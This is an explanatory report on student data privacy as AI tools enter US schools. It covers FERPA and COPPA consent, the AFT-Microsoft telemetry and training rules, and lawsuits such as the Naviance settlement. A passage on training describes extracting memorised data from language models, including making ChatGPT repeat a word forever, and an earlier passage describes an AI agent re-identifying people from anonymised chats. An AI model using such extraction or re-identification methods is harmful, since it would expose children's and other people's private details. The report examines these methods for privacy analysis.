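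The same researchers also tested data closer to a school's chat logs. They took 30 revealing conversations from a set of 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave them to an AI agent with web access. The agent correctly named one person, a member of the researchers' own group. For most of the other conversations, it could only narrow the user's identity to a broad set of people. Ordinary chats seem much harder to trace than interviews about someone's career.

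### What this means for students

Sparks reported in Education Week in September 2026 that no research on re-identification by language models had used student data. The edX and K-12 studies used student data, but neither tested a language model. Sparks gave an example of how a student might be re-identified in a school. A teacher uploads the reading exercises she uses with different groups, including one for students with a type of dyslexia. A student uploads an essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine, and the writing shows signs of the same disability. A second teacher asks the AI tool to help write a supportive letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce as soon as they got back from Maine. Together, the three inputs could reveal the child's identity, the disability and the parents' divorce.

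A stranger would find this difficult. The adults in the studies had published papers, LinkedIn pages or long posting histories. A ten-year-old usually has none of these, so the success rates probably overstate how often someone could identify a child from their data with a search engine. But the Maine example does not depend on the public web, because the three uploads sit in one vendor's database, where an employee, a hacker or an AI tool with full access could connect them. Li also warns that such risks can grow as more information becomes public. A student who is hard to find at ten may have a detailed public profile at 22, and copies of her old chats may still exist.

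### The telemetry clause

This evidence is directly relevant to the AFT-Microsoft standard, which has separate, looser rules for telemetry. The National Academy for AI Instruction defines telemetry as technical and operational data that the vendor has de-identified, so that nobody could reasonably use the data to recognise or describe a particular student or educator, or link the data to one. A vendor may keep telemetry linked to a named district for debugging, security, reliability, capacity planning and similar purposes, and "to make product improvements". It may not use telemetry to train generative models, profile students, personalise a student's AI outputs, advertise or infer behaviour.

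There are good reasons for such a clause. A vendor needs to know if its tutor crashes on older laptops or logins surge at three in the morning, and it can learn this without names or essays. The definition is also stricter than FERPA's test in one respect, because it makes no exception for observers with personal knowledge. And most of the notable re-identification results come from detailed text, which a technical log should not contain.

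One objection is that the vendor decides whether its data meet the definition. The standard sets no minimum group size and requires no test in which someone tries to recognise students. Telemetry also falls outside Covered Data, so the standard's rules on deletion and breach notices do not apply to it. Nor does the yearly statement that a vendor must give on request about its use of data for training. The standard includes the line "De-identification is not a loophole", but the same list allows de-identified data to serve as telemetry. The rule for Covered Data bars training any AI model, with an exception for safety, while the telemetry rule mentions only generative models. A vendor could therefore argue that it may use telemetry to train another type, such as a model that predicts server load.

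Technical data can be more revealing than they look. In another of Ko and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 was given two of a person's film ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix users. It succeeded 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for an older method built for the task and 53.3 percent for Claude 4.5. *Privacy Preservation and Identity Tracing Prevention in AI-Driven Eye Tracking* (2025) cites an earlier study in which machine learning re-identified 69.8 percent of children and 85.6 percent of adults from physical-activity data without the usual identifiers. Clicks in a maths program may be less distinctive than a person's movements, but nobody seems to have measured how often students can be re-identified from school software data.

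The district label adds to the risk just as an extra column does in the k-anonymity example. Many US districts have only a few hundred students. If only one student in such a district uses a screen reader, a log entry showing the district and a screen reader must be about that student. The vendor also holds the identified accounts, so unless it blurs the times in its telemetry, it could match an anonymous click at 10:14:07 to the student who was logged in at that second.

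The clause is therefore easy to defend for crash reports but much harder for "product improvements", which could describe almost anything a software company does. A minimum group size, a ban on trying to re-identify anyone and occasional tests by outsiders would answer most of the objections and hardly interfere with fixing bugs. Districts can ask for these terms now, since the standard lets them negotiate protections beyond its own.

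## Consent: who may agree on a child's behalf

A district can negotiate terms on telemetry because it signs the contract for every family it serves. Two rules let it sign without asking the parents. FERPA's school official exception lets a school share education records without consent. COPPA requires a parent's consent for children under 13, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lets the school give it in the parent's place.

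### The school official exception

FERPA normally requires a parent's written consent before a school gives a student's records to an outsider. School staff with a legitimate educational reason can open a child's file without that consent, and the regulations extend this exception to companies that work for the school if they meet four conditions.

The company must perform a service that the school would otherwise use its own employees for. Tutoring, marking and record-keeping all qualify, so an AI tutor easily meets this condition, but selling a list of final-year students to college recruiters would not.

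The school must also directly control how the company uses and maintains the records, though it need not supervise the company day by day. In its 2014 guidance, the Education Department expects most schools to establish this control through a signed contract, but accepts that a company's standard terms of service may be enough if they contain the right provisions. This condition is the easiest to meet on paper without meeting it in practice, since a small district that clicks "I agree" on a large company's terms gains little control over how the company handles the records.

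The company may use the records only for the purpose the school shared them for. A company that receives a class list to set up tutoring accounts cannot use it to advertise a summer camp.

Finally, the company may not pass the records to anyone else without the school's authorization. In the fractions example, the tutor's vendor needs it to send the girl's question to the model supplier. Contracts usually grant this authorization in advance, sometimes with a right to object. Anthropic promises on the help page for *Claude for Teachers*, a version of its AI for US school staff, to give notice before it adds a subprocessor and to allow 15 days to object.

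A school that relies on the exception must explain in its yearly FERPA notice whom it counts as a school official. It does not have to name its vendors, and FERPA gives parents no right to opt out of them. *A Case Study of a California Father Fighting His Daughter's School District*, from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes a father who did not want his daughter to have to use a Google account. As she finished third grade, the Roseville City School District told him that it would not exempt her the following year. It never sought his written consent. EFF argued that FERPA generally required his consent to share details such as a child's name, student number and birthday, but a district can answer that Google is a school official.

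### School authorization under COPPA

COPPA's text does not let schools consent on a parent's behalf. School authorization rests instead on FTC statements, which a federal judge in the Northern District of California reviewed in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc.* (2024). In 1999, the FTC wrote that its first COPPA rule "does not preclude" schools from acting as the parents' agent. In a 2020 blog post, it said that schools can consent on parents' behalf, but only if the company uses the information for a school-authorized educational purpose and for no other commercial purpose.

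In January 2024 the FTC proposed to write this practice into the COPPA rule, with definitions of a school and of a school-authorised education purpose. The final rule, published on 22 April 2025, left out these provisions. The FTC explained that the Education Department was planning changes to the FERPA regulations and that it wanted to avoid conflict between the two sets of rules. It said it would continue to enforce COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

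A vendor that follows the guidance is therefore fairly safe from the FTC, but the guidance is a blog post, and courts do not have to treat it as law. It also leaves vendors to rely on what schools tell them. IXL, which sells practice software to schools, had districts "represent and warrant" that they had authority to consent for parents. IXL recommended that schools tell families about the software, but the judge saw no evidence that the company or the districts had ever shown parents the terms.

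### The argument for school consent

The case for school consent runs roughly as follows:

1. A school acts for parents when it chooses what their children use in class.
2. It agrees only to data collection that serves education, which is why parents send their children to school.
3. Asking every parent about every tool is unworkable.
4. The school may therefore consent in the parents' place.

When three mothers from two Kansas districts sued IXL over their children's data, the company argued that they could not go to court because the districts had accepted private arbitration on the families' behalf. Judge Rita Lin rejected this in November 2024 because an agent acts under the direction of the person he represents, and nothing suggested that the parents had directed the districts' choice of vendors or contract terms. She read the FTC's 1999 statement to mean that schools can become parents'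 agents, for example by asking for permission at the start of the year, but are not agents automatically. Her ruling is about arbitration, however, and the mothers had not sued under COPPA.

An earlier court was more receptive. New Mexico's attorney general sued Google in 2020 for collecting data through its school products without asking parents. Google replied that schools are "well-positioned to obtain parental consent" because they know the parents and are in regular contact with them, according to MediaPost's *Google Defeats New Mexico AG's Lawsuit Over Student's Privacy*. That is a good reason to have schools ask parents for consent, but it doesn't justify letting schools consent for them. The judge nevertheless deferred to the FTC's guidance and dismissed the case in September 2020, as Hunton's *New Mexico AG Suit Against Google Regarding Alleged Violations of COPPA Dismissed* reports.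 In her ruling, which SecurityWeek quoted, she conceded that direct notice and consent "might be preferred in a perfect world" but held that COPPA requires only a reasonable effort.

Schools have a better argument that doesn't depend on acting as the parents' agent. Elected boards choose textbooks without each parent's agreement, and voters can replace the board. In *These Parents Want to Opt Their Kids Out of Ed Tech* (Walsh, 2026), David Rubin, a lawyer whose firm represents 115 New Jersey districts, defends required classroom technology this way. But public authority is different from parental consent, and a textbook doesn't send a company a record of how a child reads it.

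A school can consent to data collection on the grounds that it serves education, so under the FTC's guidance its consent does not cover a vendor's use of the data for other purposes. However, the school consents when it signs the agreement and can rarely see what the company does afterwards. People also disagree about whether product improvement or AI training counts as educational, and some argue that AI training needs separate consent.

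Getting parents' consent for every tool would be difficult in practice. The average US student used 48 tools in a year by Instructure's count, so a class of 25 would need 1,200 parental decisions. If each parent had a 98 percent chance of agreeing to a given tool, the chance that all 25 would agree is about 60 percent (0.98²⁵). When the FTC proposed its 2024 rule, it pointed out that if any parents refused, a school would have to give up the tool for the whole class or arrange something separate for their children.

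Lower Merion, a Pennsylvania district with 8,600 students, used to make separate arrangements for children whose parents opted them out of school devices. Yair Lev, a cardiology professor, opted his younger child out of a school iPad in kindergarten. According to Lev's court declaration, the boy did hard maths problems by hand instead and called this his favourite part of the day. But one board member said the district's policy was never meant to let families refuse school devices altogether, and the board repealed it in June 2026.

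Rubin says that his clients would struggle to write alternative assignments while keeping up with the curriculum. This is probably true for a laptop that a class uses in every lesson, but less so for a single chatbot. A school could send parents one yearly list of AI tools and let them refuse, which would take far less work than 1,200 permission slips. Oklahoma's new AI law lets parents opt their children out, according to K-12 Dive. Some districts have been willing to give up a tool for everyone. In September 2026, New York and Los Angeles, the country's two largest districts, announced one-year moratoriums on students' use of generative AI.

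A parent who keeps a child in public school has not thereby agreed to a vendor's contract. IXL also argued that the Kansas parents had accepted its terms by continuing to send their children to schools that used its software. Lin answered that Kansas makes school enrolment mandatory and that IXL had not shown that anyone used the product voluntarily.

Her reasoning also weakens the usual remedy of asking parents instead of schools. If a child whose parents refuse must sit out the lesson, many parents will sign a form they dislike. The GDPR recognises consent only if people give it freely, and it treats this as unlikely when a public authority with clear power over them asks for it. In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a municipality 200,000 kronor after a school used facial recognition to take attendance for 22 students. The school had relied on consent, but the authority held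 that students depend too much on their school for such consent to count.

European schools mostly rely on the legal ground that they need the data for a task in the public interest, rather than on consent. Families can object, and the school must then show compelling reasons to continue. This seems more honest than treating a signature as a free choice, because the school has to justify collecting the data.

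### Where the lawsuits stand

The EdTech Law Center in Austin, Texas, represents the plaintiffs in many of the US cases. In the leading one, *Cherkin v. PowerSchool*, Emily Cherkin, a Seattle mother and former teacher, sued a company that runs student information systems. Her suit, filed in May 2024, alleged that PowerSchool collected and sold students' data without effective consent. PowerSchool replied that federal law lets districts share records with contractors, so students could not expect privacy in information they had given their schools.

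Judge James Donato disagreed, ruling in March 2025 that students can reasonably expect companies to use their information for "bona fide educational purposes", according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. On this view, even if FERPA's exception allows the school to hand over a record, it doesn't settle what the company may do with it. Donato let the privacy and unjust enrichment claims proceed and dismissed others, including statutory deceit and unfair competition, with permission to refile. He was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case. PowerSchool denies the allegations and says it acts solely as a processor for schools. The case was still in progress in June 2026, according to ParentMap's *Seattle Mom Sues PowerSchool Over Student Data Privacy in Schoology, Naviance Platforms*. In separate litigation over Naviance, a college-planning platform, PowerSchool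 agreed to a proposed $17.25 million settlement without admitting fault, Government Technology reported.

*Schwarz v. Google* most directly raises the question of whether schools can consent on a child's behalf. Parents sued in April 2025, alleging that Google collects "thousands of data points that span a child's life" through its school products without their agreement, according to Poritz of Bloomberg Law. Google says it obtained consent from schools and that COPPA overrides the parents' state-law claims (the legal news service MLex, *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data*, 2025). The parents answer that Google is using laws that strengthen children's privacy to get around it (MLex, *Google can't rely on schools to get consent to collect student data*, 2025). A judge was due to consider Google's motion to dismiss in the week of 20 October 2025 (Dinzeo,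 *K-12 schools latest battleground in fight over Google's student data collection*, 2025).

Other parents have had their suits dismissed early. In August 2025 a California federal judge dismissed a suit against Instructure, which makes the learning platform Canvas, because the parents had alleged no specific facts about the taking or use of their children's data. He refused to let them use the lawsuit as a "fishing expedition" to find some (The Recorder's *Kirkland Secures First Dismissal of Children's Privacy Case in EdTech Industry* (2025)). They planned to appeal. In February 2026 another judge in the same district dismissed a similar suit against Renaissance Learning because the parents had not adequately pleaded their claims (Bloomberg Government's *Renaissance Learning Beats Suit Over Collection of Student Data* (2026)). Both cases show how hard it is to sue over data that a family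 has never seen, but they don't show that a school may consent for parents, since the reported reasons concern what the complaints left out.

The parents suing IXL can stay in court for now, but the company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the appeal was pending in August 2025.

In August 2026 Lev and six other families sued Lower Merion for the right to opt out of required devices, relying on parents' long-recognised right under the Fourteenth Amendment to direct their children's upbringing. In 2025 the Supreme Court let parents with religious objections withdraw their children from lessons that used LGBTQ-themed storybooks, but the Lower Merion families object mainly on grounds of health, safety and privacy. Rena Lindevaldsen, a law professor who sympathises with them, told Walsh that their claim may go beyond what the Court has recognised so far. Rubin thinks they are unlikely to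 win. Families at private schools generally cannot bring such claims, because the Constitution binds public bodies. A New Jersey court dismissed a father's suit against a private school partly for this reason (LCW's *Parent Challenges School's Use of Educational Technology and Subsequent Mandated Report*).

The newest case concerns whether schools themselves are free to refuse. In November 2026 Google said students would lose access to its search engine in its classroom software unless their school system also opted in to AI. On 1 December parents from eight states asked a federal court in Texas to order Google to remove its Gemini AI from its education products, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Their lawyers, in Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), accuse Google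 of coercing districts. Google says it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms. Districts have some choice. Los Angeles has switched off the AI summaries in Google searches on school-issued devices, and schools are considering other search engines. But Chromebooks are in about 80 percent of US classrooms, according to the lawsuit, and a school with no practical alternative is not much freer to refuse than the parents for whom it is supposed to consent.

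### A pupil's essay in an unapproved chatbot

Suppose a teacher pastes a seventh-grader's essay into a chatbot on her own free account and asks it to suggest feedback. She has a good educational reason, and commenting on essays is work school employees do. But the school has no contract with the chatbot's maker, so it has no direct control over the data, and the consumer terms may let the company use the essay for its own purposes. If the essay identifies the student, the school official exception probably does not apply, and the school would need the parents' written consent. COPPA does not help the family, because the teacher entered the text rather than the student.

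The teacher could remove the pupil's name, but an essay about a family's divorce may still identify its author. She might also argue that an ungraded essay is not yet an education record, a question the Supreme Court left open in *Owasso*. Neither approach is safe enough to rely on.

Even the companies have struggled to explain the boundary. Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July 2026 as a free service for individual teachers, with a privacy agreement and a promise not to train its models on their conversations. Education Week (2026) reported that Anthropic suggested teachers could upload student rosters, test data and attendance. In *Anthropic Launched Claude for Teachers. We Blocked It for Our District*, Joe Phillips says the company's examples even mentioned notes from special-education meetings. He considers Claude one of the best AI models available, but he blocked the service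 in his district.

On 21 July, Anthropic added a note that district and state policies determine whether teachers may use educational data in the service. On 28 August, it clarified that teachers need authorization from their school or district to use identifiable student information, and it replaced the examples with ones that use only de-identified classroom data. The same day, it launched a version for districts, in which the school or district is the party to the terms and privacy agreement.

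The contract for individual accounts names the teacher as the controller of the data. This defines her role in relation to Anthropic, but it cannot give her a power that FERPA leaves with the school. Even if a vendor handles a student's essay carefully, the missing school approval has practical consequences. If a parent asks Anthropic about a child's data in an individual account, the company forwards the request to the teacher. The district may not know that the data exist, and so may be unable to find or delete them.

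Many teachers have little local guidance on AI. *AI Policy in Virginia Public Schools* (Senechal, Simmons and colleagues, 2026), from the Metropolitan Educational Research Consortium at Virginia Commonwealth University, compared ten school districts. Six had no policy that explicitly mentioned AI, and the other four had only some language on it. Just two covered teachers' use, and most had not adapted their data privacy systems to AI (VCU News' *How are AI use and policy changing in schools?*). Senechal explained that schools could extend existing plagiarism and acceptable-use rules to students' use of AI, but had no existing rule on what teachers may do with it.

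Ten districts is a small sample, but a larger one gave similar results. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026, *AI Is Already in Virginia's Classrooms. The Rulebook Is Still Being Written*) searched the public documents of 50 of Virginia's 131 school divisions, the state's term for districts. They found a formal AI policy in 19 and none in 29, and two said they were writing one. Only two of 23 rural divisions had a policy, and only eight of the 19 divisions with a policy also offered AI training. Some divisions may keep their rules on staff websites, so the true number with a policy in the sample could be higher. But the sample deliberately included the 15 largest divisions, and rural divisions are more common in the state as a whole, so the statewide share with a policy could be lower than the sample's.

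The content of the policies also varies. Gloucester County bars AI systems from processing personally identifiable information, one county approves a single AI tool for students, and many divisions name no approved tools at all. Virginia now requires school boards to adopt AI policies in line with state guidance. The Code of Virginia also describes a "division-managed environment", in which the division controls who has access and logs what they do. A teacher's personal account has neither safeguard. FERPA applies even where a district has no AI policy, so a teacher cannot treat the lack of one as permission.

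### The student's own say

Students have very little formal say in any of this until they are adults.

| Student's age | Who holds FERPA rights | Whose consent COPPA requires |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | Parents | A parent's, or the school's in the parent's place |
| 13 to 17 | Parents | Nobody's |
| 18 or older, or in college | The student | Nobody's |

The gap is widest for teenagers. In the Kansas case, Lin noted that IXL's argument led to an odd result. If COPPA made schools the agents of parents, a school could sign away the privacy rights of a ten-year-old but not those of a high school student, whom COPPA does not protect.

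At 18 a student can see her records and ask for corrections herself, and the school needs her written consent for disclosures that no exception covers. But the school official exception applies to adult students too, so she still cannot stop the school from sharing her records with a vendor under that exception. Turning 18 also does not reopen the agreements that others made for her over thirteen years of school. FERPA allows schools to give younger students more rights than the law requires.

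Under the GDPR, children can consent on their own from 16, or from as young as 13 where a country has lowered the age, when an online service relies on consent and deals with them directly. This rule applies more clearly to a teenager who signs up for a chatbot at home than to a pupil whose school assigns one.

Proposals for student assent borrow from research ethics. US rules for federally funded research generally require a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough to understand, the child's own agreement, called assent. Failing to object does not count as assent. For an AI tutor, this would mean telling a twelve-year-old in plain words what data it keeps and who can read it, then asking whether she agrees.

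The main objection to asking students for their assent is that few twelve-year-olds will say no to a teacher in front of the class, and one who does still has to do the assignment. Assent would work best for features that a student can refuse and still take part in the lesson, such as a memory file or a voice recording. The AFT-Microsoft standard already allows this choice for memory, which can be switched off, but it does not require anyone to ask the student first.

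## Educational purpose: advertising, product improvement and AI training

Under the FTC's guidance, a school can consent only to educational uses of student data, so the rule's effect depends on what counts as educational. Few people would defend showing a child advertisements based on her schoolwork. Product improvement and AI training are harder cases because they benefit the company but might also help pupils.

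The principle behind these disputes is purpose limitation, which bars an organisation that collects data for one purpose from using them for an incompatible one. The GDPR makes this a general duty in Europe. An organisation must state its purposes when it collects the data, and before a new use it must consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person. The United States has no such general rule, only separate limits in student-privacy laws and contracts.

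### From running the service to selling the data

The vendor of the AI tutor could use the girl's question about 3/4 + 1/6 in many ways. It has to send the question to a model to get her a hint. An engineer may need to open the log to fix a fault, such as fractions displaying wrongly on some laptops. The vendor could notice that pupils often give up after the third hint and rewrite the hints for everyone. It could train a model on the conversation, or use many such conversations to build a separate product, such as a dyslexia test for clinics. It could show her parents an advertisement for a reading course, or sell the course's owner a list of children who say they are dyslexic.

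US rules mostly agree about hints and about sales. They disagree about the uses in between.

| Use | FERPA, for identifiable records | SOPIPA | AFT-Microsoft standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixing faults | Yes, as part of the service | Yes | Yes, mainly with telemetry |
| Improving the same product | Depends on the contract | Yes | With telemetry only |
| Training an AI model | Depends on the contract | Not mentioned | Safety tools only |
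| Building other products | No | Only educational ones, with de-identified data | No |
| Advertising | No | No targeted advertising | No |
| Sale | No | No, unless another company buys the vendor | No |

Whether FERPA allows a vendor to use student records for product improvement or AI training depends on the contract. The school official exception limits the vendor to the purpose for which the school shared the records, but the regulations do not specify how broad that purpose may be. If a district signs a contract "to provide and improve the service", the vendor can argue that improvement is part of the purpose. FERPA also has an exception for studies that aim to improve instruction, but the organisation must conduct the study for the school under a written agreement that sets its scope and length, and must destroy the records afterwards. A vendor training its own commercial model would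 have difficulty meeting these conditions.

California's SOPIPA is more specific. Its ban on targeted advertising covers ads on other websites if the company bases them on what it learned through its school product. But the law expressly allows the company to use student information to maintain, develop and improve its own product. The law predates classroom chatbots, and a vendor could plausibly argue that training the tutor's model improves the tutor. The argument is much weaker for a model supplier, because a company that passes student information to a service provider must forbid the provider by contract to use it for anything except the service.

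Other states set different limits. New York's regulations treat using student data to develop or improve products for students as a commercial purpose and forbid it. On paper, a vendor could therefore use identifiable chats from students in California, but not in New York, to rewrite its hints.

Denmark's data protection authority reached a similar result in January 2024, when it told 53 municipalities that their schools could give Google pupils' data to run its classroom software and keep it secure. They could not give Google the data to improve its products or develop new features, because the Danish law that allowed them to process the data for teaching did not cover those uses.

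### Naviance

The largest US settlement discussed here concerned web analytics, the ordinary and seemingly harmless software that companies usually rely on to improve their products. The case involved Naviance, a website where high school students plan for college, answer surveys about their career interests and exchange messages with school staff. Hobsons developed Naviance, and PowerSchool bought it in 2021. According to Government Technology, Chicago's public schools required students to use it for graduation planning and school communications, so they could not opt out.

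The site used Heap Autocapture, a tool named in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025), a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. Analytics code of this type runs in the visitor's browser and reports what the visitor does to the company that supplies the code. Developers traditionally chose which clicks to record, but autocapture tools record most clicks by default so that developers can decide later which ones are of interest. This is convenient for developers, but it is roughly the opposite of data minimisation, which means collecting only the data needed for a specific purpose.

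In August 2023 a Chicago student, identified in court papers as Q.J., sued PowerSchool, Hobsons, Heap and the Chicago school board. The complaint alleged that the defendants had collected students' names, photographs, ID numbers, graduation years, demographic details, survey answers and messages that students thought were private. The data allegedly went to Heap, Google and Microsoft, according to the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy's *PowerSchool/Naviance court settlement* (2026). The coalition is not neutral, since its co-chair helped the lawyers find Q.J. It had complained about Naviance before, citing reports by the news site The Markup that colleges could target advertisements at students through the platform, in some cases by race.

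One of Q.J.'s main claims was under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the federal wiretap law. That law usually allows an interception if one party to the communication consents, and a website's owner can argue that it was a consenting party. Consent is no defense if the purpose of the interception is a crime or another legal wrong. In August 2025 Judge Jorge Alonso let the claim proceed, which Duane Morris attributes to his finding that Q.J. had plausibly alleged violations of FERPA and Illinois's school records law. This matters for purpose limitation because families cannot sue under FERPA itself but may be able to use a violation of it to support a wiretap claim. Bloomberg Law's *Chicago Student Advances PowerSchool Suit Over Data Collection* (2025) reported that claims for breach of contract and under two other privacy laws also survived. Alonso dismissed the constitutional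 claims, and he dismissed Heap from the case for lack of jurisdiction.

No court decided whether the allegations were true. According to the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2026), the defendants handed over more than 503,000 pages of documents, and the parties agreed terms in January 2026 after four rounds of mediation. Heap accepted the court's jurisdiction for the purpose of settling. All the defendants deny wrongdoing. PowerSchool told K-12 Dive that it does not sell student data or use personal information beyond what "the district, parent, or student" has authorised. That wording would let the district alone authorise a use, and the district was also a defendant.

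Anyone in the United States who logged into Naviance as a student between 18 August 2021 and 23 January 2026 can claim an equal share of the $17.25 million settlement fund. PowerSchool identified more than 10 million such people. If all of them claimed, each would get about $1.73 before fees and costs. According to the PowerSchool Naviance settlement website, the lawyers may ask for up to 37 percent of the fund after expenses, which would cut each share to about $1.09 or less. A lawyer in the case estimated payments of about $50, the coalition reported. After a full fee, the fund could pay $50 each to only about 217,000 people, or roughly 2 percent of those eligible. If the settlement takes effect, none of the money can go back to the defendants.

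The other terms may matter more to current students:

- PowerSchool must set up a committee to review analytics and advertising technology in Naviance. For two years it may not use other companies' code there unless the committee finds that doing so is lawful. Cloud hosts and similar subprocessors are exempt.
- Heap must delete the students' data within 10 days of final judgment and its backup copies within 30.
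- PowerSchool must instruct Google, Microsoft and Hotjar, another analytics service, to delete the data they hold.
- PowerSchool must tell students in its privacy statement about the analytics and advertising technology in Naviance, and display a notice about its commitment to privacy for nine months.
- Chicago must put stronger legal terms in its vendor contracts for up to four years and have vendors attest each year, under penalty of perjury, that they believe they are complying.

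The committee is the weakest of these measures because it belongs to PowerSchool and checks only whether a tool is legal, which PowerSchool already had to do. The instruction to Google and Microsoft does not bind them, because they were not defendants. The yearly attestation seems more useful because it gives a named vendor a reason to find out what code its product runs.

Alonso gave preliminary approval on 27 February 2026 and scheduled the final hearing for 10 June (*Amended Order Preliminarily Approving Class Action Settlement Agreement*, 2026). The court's revised *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* moved the hearing to 19 August. In November, a post by a leader of the parent coalition, *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again* (Haimson, 2026), described the case as settled but mentioned no final ruling. It is therefore uncertain whether the judge has approved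 the settlement. The deletions depend on that approval because their deadlines run from final judgment.

The Naviance case is separate from the PowerSchool breach reported in January 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly-area students may be eligible for part of $17.25 million Naviance settlement*. The alleged harm did not require anyone to break into Naviance.

### What training does with a student's words

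Analytics code sends a record of a student's behaviour to another company, which can delete it later. Training an AI model on her work is harder to undo.

A language model predicts text. During training, a program gives the model part of a passage and compares its prediction of the next word with the real one. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The program then slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the real word more likely. Suppose a pupil's essay includes the sentence "We drove home from Maine", and the model gave "Maine" a probability of 2 percent. The usual measure of the error is the negative logarithm of that probability:

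−ln(0.02) ≈ 3.91

If an adjustment raises the probability to 3 percent, the error falls to about 3.51. The program does this for every word and may go through the essay several times.

The model does not store the essay as a file, and one essay among billions of pages normally has almost no visible effect. But if a passage is distinctive or appears often, the adjustments made in training can add up until the model reproduces it word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 came word for word from the training data, and some contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses. In 2023 a team that included Carlini extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries, largely by asking it to repeat a single word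 forever.

These models learned from public web pages, so the results don't show how often a school's AI tutor would repeat a child's essay. Pupils' work is rarely copied across the web, which lowers the risk. But a vendor adapting a model for schools may train it on a much smaller collection and go through that collection many times, which raises the risk. Companies can also remove duplicates, filter out personal details and limit the influence of any single document, though limiting influence usually makes the model less accurate. The earlier evidence on masking names suggests that filters would miss many personal details.

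A family may not want a child's writing used to train a commercial AI model, even if nobody could extract the text from the model. Deleting the essay from the vendor's database after training does not undo its effect on the model.

### Parental consent for AI training under COPPA

The 2025 COPPA rule requires a service to let parents agree to its own collection and use of their child's data without also agreeing to disclosure to third parties, unless that disclosure is integral to the service. Any other disclosure needs separate parental consent. In the explanation published with the rule, the Federal Trade Commission stated that disclosing children's information to a third party to train or develop AI is not integral, and grouped it with disclosure for money or advertising. The provision does not mention AI, so a vendor that disagreed could challenge that interpretation in court.

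The requirement applies only when data go to a third party. In the fractions example, the rule does not treat a model supplier as a third party if it uses the question only to return a hint, because it is supporting the service. If the supplier keeps the question to train its own models, it becomes a third party and the vendor needs separate consent. A vendor that trains its own model on its own users' chats does not need separate consent, but it must still tell parents about the use and get their general consent, and it may not keep the data indefinitely.

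School authorization covers only educational uses, so a school probably could not consent to a supplier training a general-purpose model on student data. A district might claim that training the tutor its own pupils use is educational, and the FTC has not clearly resolved that question.

### Whether school data make better tools

Vendors have a reasonable case for training AI on pupils' data. Language models learn mainly from text written by adults, and children make different mistakes. An AI tutor trained on thousands of examples of pupils adding fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators should recognise that error faster. Speech recognition is a clearer example. Software trained mostly on adult voices tends to misunderstand young children, a serious fault in a reading program. English learners and disabled pupils may be affected most, because general training data includes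 few examples from them. A ban on training could therefore leave the children who most need help with the worst tools.

Critics who accept these arguments can still ask why the data must come from children who cannot refuse. A company could pay families who volunteer, or ask experienced teachers to write out typical mistakes. Volunteers could probably provide most of the recordings of children's speech that companies need. Much product improvement needs only aggregate figures, such as the share of pupils who give up after the third hint. The pupils whose data train the model may also have left school before the better version arrives, while the company can sell it for years.

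Vendors could resolve part of this disagreement by training the same tutor with and without pupils' data and measuring how much children learn from each version. If the data made little difference, collecting it would be hard to justify. A large improvement would strengthen the case for asking families' permission, but it would not show that a district may decide for them.

### The training ban in the AFT-Microsoft standard

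The AFT-Microsoft standard is mostly in line with the critics' position. Under its Principle 1, a vendor may not use Covered Data to train, fine-tune, benchmark or otherwise improve any AI model. The National Academy for AI Instruction defines training as any use of data that alters a model's parameters or behaviour. This covers studying pupils' chats to rewrite the model's standing instructions, even if its parameters do not change. The ban on benchmarking also stops vendors from testing a new model on real pupils' questions.

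The ban also covers de-identified and aggregated data derived from Covered Data, apart from the telemetry exception. This is its biggest advance on FERPA and SOPIPA, which both loosen their limits once names and other identifiers are removed. Synthetic data are allowed only if the vendor made them without Covered Data, so a vendor cannot get around the ban by generating artificial conversations from real ones. The ban applies to data collected before the agreement and continues after the agreement ends. It covers the vendor's subprocessors, but not another company's model that a user connects to the product.

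Principle 3 adds that a vendor may not use Covered Data for advertising, product development or research. Outside researchers learned how teachers use Colleague AI by studying the company's logs. A drawback of the research ban is that a vendor under the standard probably could not share such logs for a similar study.

The one exception to the training ban is for safety and security. A program that spots signs of self-harm, for example, needs to tell a desperate message from a joke, and real messages help it learn the difference. To use the exception, a vendor must meet all of these conditions:

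- The processing is reasonably necessary to detect, prevent, investigate or remedy harm to users or threats to the product's security. The examples include self-harm, grooming, bullying, threats of violence and unauthorised access.
- The vendor uses the data only for that purpose, and not for profiling, personalisation, advertising or other products.
- It processes the minimum amount of data that the purpose requires.
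- It keeps the data only as long as the safety purpose or the law requires, then deletes or de-identifies them.
- On request, it maintains records that allow an audit of how it used the data.
- It does not use the data to improve a general-purpose or generative model, although it may improve or test a specific safety tool.

The vendor has the burden of proving that it meets them. On request, a senior officer must also sign a yearly statement that the vendor used no Covered Data for training outside the exception, and that nothing learned from the data passed from the vendor's safety systems into another model or product.

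Two details could weaken the exception. A vendor's duty to keep audit records seems to begin when someone asks for them, so a district that asks after a problem may find no earlier records. The standard also lets a vendor build its safety functions into a broader model. If the same parameters both detect bullying and write hints, training them on pupils' messages to improve detection may also change the hints, and the officer could find it very difficult to sign the yearly statement honestly. A vendor can avoid this by keeping its safety classifier as a separate model, and a district can ask for that in its contract.

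## Monitoring of students' devices and behaviour

The safety exception in the AFT-Microsoft standard lets a vendor look for signs of self-harm or bullying in its own product. Many US schools also pay a separate company to look for the same signs in nearly everything students type on school accounts. *Hand in hand*, a survey report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, defines student activity monitoring as using technology to track students' online activity, including their searches, emails and screens.

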